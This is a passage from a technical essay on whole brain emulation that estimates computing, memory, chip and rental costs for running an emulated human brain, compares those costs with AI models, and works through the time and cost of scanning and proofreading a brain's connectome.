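which is 800 times less than before. The total falls by a factor of only about 44, to 3.2 × 10^17, because the five-compartment neurons still need updating at every step. Their voltages change continuously, and no simple formula gives the result after an arbitrary interval.

The real saving is probably smaller. At five spikes per second, the synapses need 8.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If irregular memory access triples the computing power needed for each event, and an allowance for learning doubles the total, the model needs about 10^18 FLOP/s, so a range of 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s is reasonable for it. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in large, busy networks, managing so many events could cancel much of the saving.

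The saving from event-driven synapses also depends on keeping the neurons simple. With 100 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need about 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which event-driven synapses would not reduce. Modelling dendrites more accurately therefore increases the total computation by a much larger factor in an event-driven simulation than in one that updates everything.

### What these figures leave out

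Neither of the two reference models includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulation or glia, so both describe an emulation whose synapses undergo no lasting change. Some of these missing processes would probably take little computing power to add. A learning rule that runs only when spikes arrive, and takes 100 operations per spike, would add 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s at a firing rate of one spike per second. Processes that take minutes or hours would add little because they need few updates.

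Simulating the chemicals that drift between cells may also be feasible. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 trillion cubes a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Tracking 100 chemicals in every cube, with 100 updates a second and ten operations per update, would take about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than half of what the five-compartment neurons would need. But this estimate covers only the chemicals' movement. Modelling their effects inside each cell could take far more computing power, and nobody knows how many variables that would require.

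Simulating calcium could take a lot of computing power. In some theories of learning, the calcium level inside a synapse determines whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. Updating that level 1,000 times a second in every synapse, at ten operations per update, would alone take 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than everything else in the event-driven model. Whether an emulation needs this depends on which details matter for accuracy, which is still unresolved.

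The figures also exclude the computing needed to fit the model to data before running it. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general estimate for this. But a virtual body and surroundings would add little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would need several hundred trillion FLOP/s, about a thousandth of what the brain would need.

### Why Carlsmith's estimate is so much lower

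A widely cited estimate of the brain's computing power is only 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020) gives it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote to help the funder Open Philanthropy judge when AI might match people at various tasks. He considers it more likely than not that this is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does.

That is a different goal from copying a brain. One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's mechanisms, but includes only the detail a computer would need to perform as well as the brain. With this method he estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for ordinary signalling between neurons and for learning, and he argues that the brain's other signals would not add much. Another method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scales up the computing power they need for it to the whole brain.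 The engineer Hans Moravec had used the retina this way and estimated about 10^14 instructions per second.

An emulation must reproduce how the retina's cells detect edges, while a program that only has to detect edges as well as the retina does can ignore this. If each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses received one spike per second, 10^15 FLOP/s would allow about six operations for each spike a synapse received, with none left for the neurons. The five-compartment model uses about 100 operations per spike, and far more for the neurons.

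Carlsmith's figure is therefore no reason to think an emulation could run on 10^15 FLOP/s, though a less demanding program derived from one might. If anything, his estimate supports the skeptics' case, since it suggests that a system built only to perform the brain's tasks could run on hundreds of times less computing power than an emulation.

### Memory and communication

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to be able to hold the brain's connections in working memory within the foreseeable future, and thought processing speed was the more serious problem. Since then, processing speed has grown faster than the speed of moving data, and engineers call the resulting gap the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that every two years, peak computing speed tripled, while the speed of reading memory grew by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips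 by 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates multiply computing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by about 110 and link speed by about 29.

Brain simulation suffers from it badly, because each piece of data needs so little arithmetic. If a synapse takes up 16 bytes, 170 trillion of them occupy 2.7 petabytes, or 2.7 million gigabytes. Reading them all 10,000 times a second would mean moving 27 billion gigabytes every second. An H100, a common AI chip from Nvidia, can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so the job would take about nine million of them. The arithmetic would take only about 210,000, at 67 trillion operations per second each. (The chip's advertised speed is much higher, but it applies to multiplying dense matrices, which brain simulations rarely do.)

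Event-driven simulation removes most of this traffic, because the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives. But the synapses still have to be in memory, and then capacity becomes the limit. An estimate posted on an online forum puts one emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. The same estimate gives 3 to 5 petabytes for the state of the synapses, including the extra variables needed for learning. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so

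3 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips
5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

The forum's range is lower because it assumes compression. Storing some numbers less precisely saves about a third of the memory. Getting down to 20,000 or 10,000 chips would also require deleting between half and nine tenths of the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after that, and if memories are spread over many weak synapses, this pruning could delete part of what the scan was meant to preserve. Without pruning, 40,000 to 60,000 H100s is a better estimate. By comparison, the arithmetic of the event-driven model would occupy only 4,500 to 15,000 of them. Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so 10,400 to 17,400 of them could store 3 to 5 petabytes.

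Memory use in existing software supports a figure of this size. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fit 2.53 billion synapses on each graphics processor (GPU) with 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 25 bytes per synapse. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill 4.3 petabytes.

The roadmap's highest figure for storage, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, seems to be a mistake. Zanichelli and colleagues quote it as the top of the range, but it assumes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes.

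The El Capitan supercomputer has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a speed of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In theory, that is enough to run one event-driven emulation with five-compartment neurons in real time. In practice, the chips would also have to exchange spikes. One neuron's spike may have to reach synapses on hundreds of chips, and a different set of neurons fires at every step, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

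*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters even in a small network. The team simulated a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, on Graphcore chips, which have many small cores, each with its own fast memory beside it. They stored each synapse with the neuron it leads to, and grouped the cores so that each received only the spikes it might need. With four chips, the model ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this circuit. With eight, it slowed to 15.6 times at best, although each core had half as much work. Updating the neurons took less time than any other part of the simulation.

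But each chip has so little of this fast memory that the circuit needed at least four chips. At that density, a human brain's synapses would fill about 2.3 million. The team's program also builds its routing table in advance, which takes about 130 seconds. If an emulation could grow new synapses, the program would have to keep changing the table while it ran.

### Neuromorphic chips

Engineers have designed neuromorphic chips specifically for spiking networks. These chips place memory next to the circuits that act as neurons, and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a much larger system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 Hala Points to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and more than 1,300 to match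 the number of synapses.

The more efficient hardware is less flexible. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi chips restrict the precision of a model's synapses, the delays of its signals and the behaviour of its neurons. BrainScaleS-2, which represents neurons with analogue circuits, has 131,072 synapses per chip, so the square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. SpiNNaker, which has about a million simple processors at full size, uses time steps of one millisecond. When researchers ran the same circuit on it in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it was 20 times slower than real time. They reached real time only by redistributing the work in a way that suited this particular model.

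These limits matter for emulation because nobody yet knows which neuron model will be good enough. A chip designed around point neurons might be useless if accuracy depends on dendrites. That is one reason Schöfmann's team preferred chips they could reprogram in seconds.

The main attraction of neuromorphic hardware is its low energy use. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse, close to the lowest figure reported for this circuit. If each of 170 trillion synapses received one spike per second, the hardware would use about 2.2 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. This estimate is for point neurons and excludes the rest of the computer.

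### How fast an emulation could run

If an emulation ran many times faster than a person, it could do years of thinking in weeks. Adding chips does not guarantee this, as the Graphcore test showed, because each step depends on the one before. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation running N times faster than real time has

100 / N microseconds

to finish each step, including any exchange of spikes between chips.

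Suppose a program spreads the five-compartment model over 20,000 H100s. Each chip then simulates 4.3 million neurons, and at about 345 operations per neuron, one step requires 1.5 billion operations. An H100 can do about 130 trillion lower-precision operations per second, so this takes 11 microseconds. To run at five times real time, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for handling synapses and sending spikes. At ten times real time, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is less than the neurons alone require.

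Using 50,000 chips, which might be necessary for memory anyway, would cut the time for the neuron calculations to less than 5 microseconds. But sending even an empty message across a large computer and back takes about a microsecond, which is all the time available at 100 times real time. The forum estimate is that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed on current hardware. That seems about right, though optimistic given how far below real time the largest simulations have run.

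The limit is somewhat looser than the formula implies. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that chips can wait between exchanges of spikes for as long as the shortest delay between a spike and its effect on a neuron on another chip. If every signal that crosses between chips would take at least a millisecond to travel in a real brain, the chips could exchange spikes once every ten steps. A program could take advantage of this by keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip, though some neighbours would always end up on different ones. Future chips with faster links would also raise the limit. Reaching thousands of times human speed would take a different kind of hardware or a much simpler model.

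### Large simulations so far

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu and colleagues simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. It ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and almost 120 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. An earlier project simulated a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer. The 2025 model of the mouse cortex on Fugaku was much smaller, but its neurons had multiple compartments. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, representing each with a single square millimetre.

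| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 times slower |
| Mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | Fugaku | About 32 times slower |
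| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 32 GPUs | About 15 times slower |
| One square millimetre of cortex | 77,000 | 300 million | Point | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster |

Lu's run is less demanding than its size suggests. It has 28 percent of the brain's synapses and updates its neurons every millisecond, a tenth as often as the models above. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a later paper on the platform, puts the total memory of the GPUs at 224 terabytes. That is less than five bytes per synapse, and identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. Golosio and colleagues say that the platform does not store information about individual synapses. An emulation would have to store this information, because individual synapses distinguish one person's brain from another's.

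The run also shows that such a machine spends little of its time calculating. *Digital Twin Brain* gives the cluster's theoretical peak as 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In the 65 seconds it took to simulate one second of brain activity, the cluster could have done about 8 × 10^18 operations. If we allow 100 operations for each spike that reached a synapse and for each update of a neuron, the model needed about 4 × 10^16, or half a percent of that. Most of the remaining capacity was presumably lost to waiting for memory and for other chips.

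Golosio and colleagues, mostly at research centres in Italy and at Jülich in Germany, are preparing for larger networks that do store every synapse. They extrapolate that Jülich's supercomputer, JUPITER, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many neurons as the human cortex has and well over half the synapses of a whole brain. Their largest actual runs used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, enough for about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. For larger networks, they had four GPUs build their own shares of the network as though the rest existed, and measured the time and memory this took. No spikes passed through these larger networks, so the tests didn't measure how fast they would run.

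The scaling tests used a random network with one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. Random networks are suitable for testing software because they are easy to enlarge and no easier to run than organised ones. But a computer can simulate such a network with as many neurons as a brain without reproducing any of the brain's functions.

The human-scale models have more structure than that, but nothing in them is specific to one person at the level of single cells. Lu's team used brain scans to set the density of neurons and the probability of a connection between any two regions, in blocks of tissue three millimetres wide. After they fitted the model to functional MRI recordings, its activity correlated with the recordings at 0.75 across the cortex. The cerebellum model also used connections drawn from statistical distributions, and it reproduced the firing rates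 of some cells during a reflex that moves the eyes. In both models, a different set of connections drawn from the same probabilities would probably have worked about as well, whereas reshuffling a person's synapses in this way would erase all their memories.

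## Would emulations cost too much to be useful?

An emulation that needs 20,000 H100 AI chips, rented at $2 an hour each, would cost $40,000 an hour to run. A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour, so an hour of the emulation's work would cost 200 times as much.

### The price of an hour

H100s now rent for more than $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The transaction figure is probably closer to what a customer renting thousands of chips would pay, because it gives more weight to large rentals.

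An emulation that keeps all its synapses may need 40,000 to 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 10,400 to 17,400 of the newer B300 (Blackwell Ultra) chips. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

| Chips | Rent per chip-hour | Cost per hour | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | $2.00 | $40,000 | 200 |
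| 20,000 H100s | $2.74 | $54,800 | 274 |
| 40,000 H100s | $2.74 | $109,600 | 548 |
| 60,000 H100s | $2.74 | $164,400 | 822 |
| 10,400 B300s | $7.19 | $74,800 | 374 |
| 17,400 B300s | $7.19 | $125,100 | 626 |

The emulation might think faster than a person. At five times human speed, which is about the most that current hardware could manage, 20,000 H100s at $2.74 per chip-hour would cost about $11,000 per hour of thought, or 55 times the professional's rate. If the emulation has to sleep eight hours a day, its owner still pays for the chips during sleep, which raises the cost of each waking hour by 50%. A frozen emulation could skip sleep by restarting from a saved, rested state, since it forms no lasting memories that a restart would erase.

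Rents include the chip owner's profit, so buying would be cheaper. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server in India at 25 million to 40 million rupees. At 90 rupees to the dollar, that is $35,000 to $56,000 per chip. Spread over six years of continuous use, each chip would cost between 66 cents and $1.06 an hour, and 20,000 chips would cost $13,000 to $21,000 an hour, before electricity, buildings and staff. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, which costs $1,120 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity alone would cost more than the wages of five professionals. Cheaper chips therefore won't bring the cost of an emulation down to a professional's wage unless they also use less energy.

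### Waiting for cheaper hardware

If the price of hardware halves every T years, a gap of size G closes in

T × log₂ G years

A 200-fold gap needs about 7.6 halvings (log₂ G), and the 822-fold gap in the table needs 9.7. Tripling the number of chips and raising the rent therefore adds only about two halvings.

T depends on whether the machine is limited by arithmetic, memory speed or the speed of links between chips. Hardware trends from Zanichelli and colleagues give a rough lower limit. If every new chip cost the same as the one it replaced, arithmetic per dollar would double every 1.3 years, and a 200-fold gain would take about 10 years. The same gain would take about 23 years for memory speed and about 31 for links between chips. But new chips usually cost more than old ones. Over the long run, the price of GPU arithmetic has halved roughly every two to two and a half years. At that rate,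 the 200-fold gap would close in 15 to 19 years.

The cost of an emulation depends mainly on memory capacity, which seems to be getting cheaper more slowly than arithmetic. At the rents in the table, a gigabyte costs 3.4 cents an hour on an H100 and 2.5 cents on a B300, which came out about three years later. If memory kept getting cheaper at that rate, 27 percent every three years, a 200-fold fall would take about 50 years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and their rents reflect much more than their memory. Still, a forecast based only on the price of arithmetic is probably too optimistic.

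The gap has widened over the past year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that memory chips also became much more expensive. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for more in October 2026 than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The B300's price of $7.19 is up from $4.55 a year earlier.

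Chip rents then fell in November, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, cites an industry executive who says that multi-year rents for some advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Even a 40 percent fall is only about three quarters of a halving on a logarithmic scale.

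### Paying by the token and paying by the hour

Leading AI models cost about $10 to $30 per million output tokens in 2026. A token is about three quarters of a word, so a 2,000-word memo is about 2,700 tokens and costs 3 to 8 cents to write. An emulated expert who spent four hours on the memo would cost about $219,000, several million times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the difference. The expert's four hours include reading, false starts and deciding what the memo should recommend, while the 8 cents pays only for the final text. An AI system that generated 100 tokens of reasoning and drafts for every token it kept would cost $2.70 to $8, and one that worked unattended for days could cost far more. The founder of one Indian company told Mint that the company's monthly cloud spending had risen tenfold since it began building AI agents. The ratio also assumes that the AI's memo is usable.

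Tokens are also cheap because all users share the same model parameters, which a chip can read from memory once and apply to many requests. Emulations of different people could not share synapse data in this way because their synapses differ. Copies of one frozen emulation could share their wiring, but each would need its own record of every neuron's voltage and every synapse's supply of transmitter.

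S&P Global Energy now publishes daily prices for four Nvidia chips, both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Converting between the two prices requires knowing how many tokens a chip produces per hour with a given model. People don't think in tokens, so emulations have no such conversion rate.

A fairer comparison is with what else the same chips could do. If a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, the same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. At $2.74 per chip-hour, each copy would cost $22 to $44 an hour, less than the professional. Even if future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies. An employer would choose the emulation only if an hour of its work were worth more than everything those copies could do in that hour. That could be true of a job that AI cannot do at all, but it is hard to see how it could be true of ordinary office work.

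Price changes in 2026 weakened the economic case for emulations. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices have fallen over time while GPU rents have risen. An executive at the cloud provider Neysa told Mint that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50 to 70 percent. AI developers can offset higher rents by getting more tokens out of each chip, but an emulation's builders could make similar gains only by changing the model of the brain.

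### Why AI might always be cheaper

Cheaper hardware could eventually bring the cost of running an emulation down to a professional's wage, but it would also make AI cheaper. Skeptics therefore argue that however much emulations improve, they will never compete with AI at ordinary cognitive work.

Critics point out that evolution had to build the brain from living cells, with slow signals and only the learning rules that chemistry allows. Much of the brain also controls breathing, movement and hunger, which aren't needed for work such as writing a legal memo. The brain also has far more synapses than its experience could specify. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so 170 trillion synapses come to about 67,000 per second of life. That ratio may suit an animal, which can add synapses more easily than it can gain experience. On a computer, however, each synapse takes up expensive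 memory. AI developers can use fewer parameters and more training data, but a faithful emulation has to keep the brain's ratio of synapses to experience.

Tyler made an early form of this argument in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*. He calls the brain "an extremely poor quality component" and expects interest in copying it to fade once other machines can think, much as few engineers want aeroplanes with flapping wings. He adds that the organisations best placed to pay for machine intelligence, such as search companies and hedge funds, want enormous systems with superhuman abilities and have little use for one the size of a single person.

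The comparison with flight has held up fairly well. Today's AI systems learned to write code and prose by training on data, without anyone scanning a brain. Tyler is less fair to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The 20,000 H100s draw 700,000 times as much because they are simulating a very different kind of machine. Hardware that worked more like a brain would waste less power. At the 2.2 megawatts estimated earlier for a brain of point neurons on the Graphcore chips, electricity would cost about $176 an hour, which is close to a professional's wage, excluding the cost of the chips.

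A better reason to expect AI to stay ahead is that its developers can make any change that improves the results, whereas an emulation's builders can make only changes that preserve the person. If someone did learn from an emulation how to think with less computation, AI developers could use the discovery too, and leave out the person's memories and need for sleep. An emulation's advantage would therefore have to come from being a particular human, though this doesn't prove that AI can do everything a person can.

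### Hanson's economic case

Hanson's argument that emulations would transform the economy compares them with human workers. Suppose an em costs c dollars an hour to run and thinks s times as fast as a person. An hour of its work then costs c/s. The scan and the research behind it are a fixed cost F, which the owner can spread over K copies that each work H hours, so the full cost of an hour of work is

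c/s + F/(K × H)

If the first em costs $10 billion and 10,000 copies each do 10,000 hours of work, the fixed cost adds only $100 per hour, and more copies would lower that figure. The copies also need no schooling. Tyler accepts this advantage, though he thinks machines could often train at high speed instead.

The copying that Hanson describes begins once c/s falls below the wage w for some job, and it then drives w down towards c/s. At present rents, c/s is at least $11,000, so the copying could not start.

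It also could not start if AI already did the job for less. If an hour of equivalent AI work costs a, an em's owner needs

c/s < min(w, a)

Hanson's argument therefore depends on his assumption that other AI will still lag far behind. That was a reasonable bet when he first wrote about uploads in 1994. Supporters could also argue, as Tyler reports, that progress towards other kinds of AI was harder to predict.

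Less productive workers still find jobs because more productive ones can't do everything. This principle, called comparative advantage, may protect biological humans, whose bodies can't be used to run AI. It doesn't protect ems, because their owners can use the same chips to run AI instead. An em must therefore earn at least as much as AI would earn on its hardware. If AI becomes more valuable, competition for chips can raise their rent, and so the cost of running an em, even if the em has not changed.

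### Making an emulation cheaper

The first working emulation would let its builders find out which details they can leave out. They could save its state, remove one mechanism, run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Researchers can't do this with a living brain because they can't restore it to exactly the same state.

Not every simplification would save money. Replacing five-compartment neurons with point neurons would cut the arithmetic in the event-driven model by a factor of about seven, but the emulation would need as many chips as before, because they are needed mainly to store synapses. To run at human speed for $200 an hour at current rates, it would have to fit on 73 H100s, which hold 5.8 terabytes, or about a quarter of a bit for each of the brain's synapses. Even if the builders deleted nine synapses in ten, they would have fewer than three bits for each one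 left, and identifying the neuron it connects to takes 37. Simplification could still shorten the wait for cheaper hardware, since a tenfold saving in memory would remove the need for 3.3 of the 7.6 halvings.

Distillation, which would train a new network to imitate the emulation, could save much more, because the new network need not contain the brain's synapses. Engineers could record every simulated spike as training data, which they could not do in lo-fi uploading. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, they could train a replacement for each region on the signals that enter and leave it, then swap it in and test the whole emulation. If the brain does not divide cleanly, they would have to rely on speech and actions, which provide far less information per hour.

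Carlsmith estimates that performing the brain's tasks takes 10^15 FLOP/s. About 15 H100s can supply that for $41 an hour, well below the professional's rate, so an emulation might be cheap to run. But nobody knows whether that much computing power would also be enough to reproduce one person's memories and habits.

Distillation probably works best for short stretches of behaviour. A network might learn to reproduce a person's next few seconds from a modest number of examples. To predict what she will believe after six months of new evidence, it has to learn how she changes, and each example takes six simulated months to produce. The emulation that produces the examples must also be able to learn, so it can't be frozen. On 20,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour each, one simulated year at human speed would cost $480 million. If the same hardware ran the emulation five times faster, the year would take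 about ten weeks and cost $96 million, and it would provide one example of how a year might go.

Small errors also matter more over a year. Suppose the distilled copy has a 1 percent chance each day of departing permanently from anything the person might have done. Its chance of avoiding this for a year is 0.99^365, or less than 3 percent.

If the emulation is conscious, it would live through the tests that produce this training data. Engineers would want to put it through the same dilemma thousands of times with small variations, some of them frightening, and would then switch most of the copies off. The person may have agreed to this before the scan, but a copy in its third simulated year of tests could reasonably disagree. Skipping the long runs would reduce the moral harm, but would also remove the evidence about how the person changes.

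### When the price matters less

Someone who wants an emulation in order to survive, rather than to get work done cheaply, doesn't need it to run all the time or start straight away. Storing its 3 to 5 petabytes of data at $20 per terabyte per month, a typical cloud price, costs $60,000 to $100,000 a month, which is less than the cost of running 20,000 H100s for two hours. Her estate could keep the data for decades and start the emulation when hardware was cheap enough. For backups, a high running cost is therefore mostly a reason to wait, provided that somebody keeps paying for the storage.

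Neuroscientists can also afford high hourly prices, because many experiments last minutes or hours, and they can start with smaller animals. A mouse has about 1/1,200 as many neurons as a person. If the same ratio holds for synapses, an emulated mouse would need about 16 H100s and cost roughly $45 an hour. Even if the true figure is several times higher, cost is a weak objection to emulating mice for research.

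Using emulations for trusted human judgement is harder to justify. The living expert charges $200 an hour, and hiring her doesn't require her to give up her brain. Her emulation would be useful only if she had died, if she were needed in many places at once, or if someone wanted to test her judgement under exactly repeatable conditions. Running many copies would soon use up the supply of chips. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of that would run 20 emulations, or about seven if each needed 60,000 chips.

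Some supporters would settle for a single emulation as a working example of human values for AI developers to study. Skeptics reply that language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people. An emulation could add evidence about what a particular person would conclude after years of reflection, but only through the same long runs that make distillation require so much computation.

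## How long would it take to scan and map a human brain?

With today's electron microscopes, imaging a human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Running day and night, 19,000 microscopes could finish in ten years, but only a handful of facilities have several of them. Software and people would then have to trace 86 billion neurons through the images and correct the tracing errors, which until recently seemed likely to cost more than the imaging.

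### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians fix a laboratory animal's brain as they kill the animal, by pumping in chemicals that preserve the tissue's structure. They then remove the brain and cut it into slabs, so that stains can soak in and many microscopes can share the work. Zanichelli and colleagues say that samples a millimetre thick give reliable results, but that larger brains are harder to cut smoothly.

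For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out. Some microscopes send electrons through sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, so a one-millimetre slab may yield more than 30,000 sections. Others photograph the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photograph the new surface.

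For expansion microscopy, technicians embed the tissue in the swelling gel, often in two or three stages. Current methods usually start with sections 50 to 70 thousandths of a millimetre thick and take four to five days, most of it waiting. If the tissue grows 16-fold in every direction, a whole human brain would become about five cubic metres of gel. Technicians stain all the protein in the sample to show the shapes of cells, and add antibodies to mark particular proteins.

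With either kind of microscope, software then aligns the images, identifies which parts of each image belong to the same neuron, and finds the synapses. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If the software made one mistake in every 100,000 images when tracing an axon, it would make one every two millimetres, and some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spinal cord. People therefore have to check the results, which is called proofreading.

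### Microscope-years

The imaging time depends on the volume of tissue V, the volume v of one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), and the number of voxels r that a microscope records per second:

time = V / (v × r)

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometres across. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and record up to 200 million voxels per second on average, including time for sample changes and repairs. At that rate, one microscope would take about 80 years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 years.

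LICONN, the most advanced expansion method for mapping every cell in a sample, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, a rate of about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. A microscope called ExA-SPIM, which lights up one thin sheet of tissue at a time, records voxels about 56 times faster, but its images are too coarse for this kind of mapping. Nobody has yet shown that a microscope can combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution.

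| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human | Microscopes for a ten-year human scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 80 | 190,000 | 19,000 |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | 370 | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 7 | 16,000 | 1,600 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Connectomics researchers typically want voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide, and doubling the width cuts the number of voxels by a factor of eight. At 20 nanometres, the human scan would take about 24,000 microscope-years by electron microscopy. The 91-beam microscope can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts, 18 times its best average. If engineers could keep it running at that rate, even the 10-nanometre scan would take only about 11,000 microscope-years. However, some systems average only 100 million voxels per second, which would double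 the estimate of 190,000 microscope-years for the 10-nanometre scan.

The microscopes also differ greatly in price. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. An ExA-SPIM costs roughly $175,000 to $250,000. Scanning a human brain in a year at the hoped-for resolution would take 16,000 of them, at a total cost of about $3 billion to $4 billion. LICONN used a standard light microscope.

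Expansion microscopy also shows proteins that electron microscopy misses. LICONN marks proteins on both sides of the synapse, which lets researchers tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and it can reveal gap junctions. But a microscope can distinguish only about four to six labels at once, so mapping 20 proteins takes several rounds of staining and imaging. If every round covered the whole brain at full resolution, five rounds would turn 16,000 microscope-years into 80,000. LICONN's developers may have found a way to avoid some of this imaging. They trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from cell shapes alone, and its predictions were highly accurate on images kept out of training. The software could not locate a protein that leaves no visible trace in a cell's shape.

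The laboratory work before imaging would be large but manageable. A human brain divides into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. If each block needs 1.5 hours of hands-on work, the total is 1.8 million hours, or about a year's work for 900 people. However, these blocks are 14 to 20 times as thick as the sections expansion laboratories normally use, so the estimate assumes the chemistry will also work at this thickness.

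### What researchers have mapped so far

The first connectome, of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, took more than ten years to trace by hand. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) lists the complete maps made since then, including those of the brain of a fruit fly larva, the brain and nerve cord of adult flies, and the larva of a marine worm.

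The adult fly brain is the largest of these. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in 2024, describes a female's brain, which has about 130 million synapses. A human brain has 1.3 million times as many. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, published in 2025, describes a male's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Researchers have also imaged the whole brains of several zebrafish larvae, and by September 2025 they had finished the automatic tracing and were proofreading it.

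The best-known maps of mammalian brains each cover about a cubic millimetre. The mouse map, MICrONS, contains around 100,000 neurons from the visual cortex. The human map, H01, comes from the temporal lobe and covers less than a millionth of a brain. Neither is finished in the way the fly maps are. As of September 2025, proofreaders had fully corrected about 1,700 of the mouse neurons and about 100 of the 16,000 human ones.

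Mapping a worm neuron in the 1980s cost an estimated $16,500, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli's team, includes a chart in which the cost per neuron approaches $1 by 2030. The chart also marks the prices per neuron at which a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion (about $14) and a human one $100 billion (about $1.16).

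The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months. That is possible if software replaces most of the human work, but the past trend doesn't predict it. The two historical prices are also for different animals, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Correcting the local part of one pyramidal neuron's axon in MICrONS takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour that is $400, and a laboratory may pay a company $500 to $1,000 to do it.

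### The cost of proofreading

Tracing software can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons into one. Proofreaders examine the shapes and the original images to decide which pieces belong together. The female fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years of this work, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. With 140,000 neurons and a working year of 2,000 hours, that is less than half an hour per neuron. For the male fly's larger map, 29 experts spent about 44 person-years over three years.

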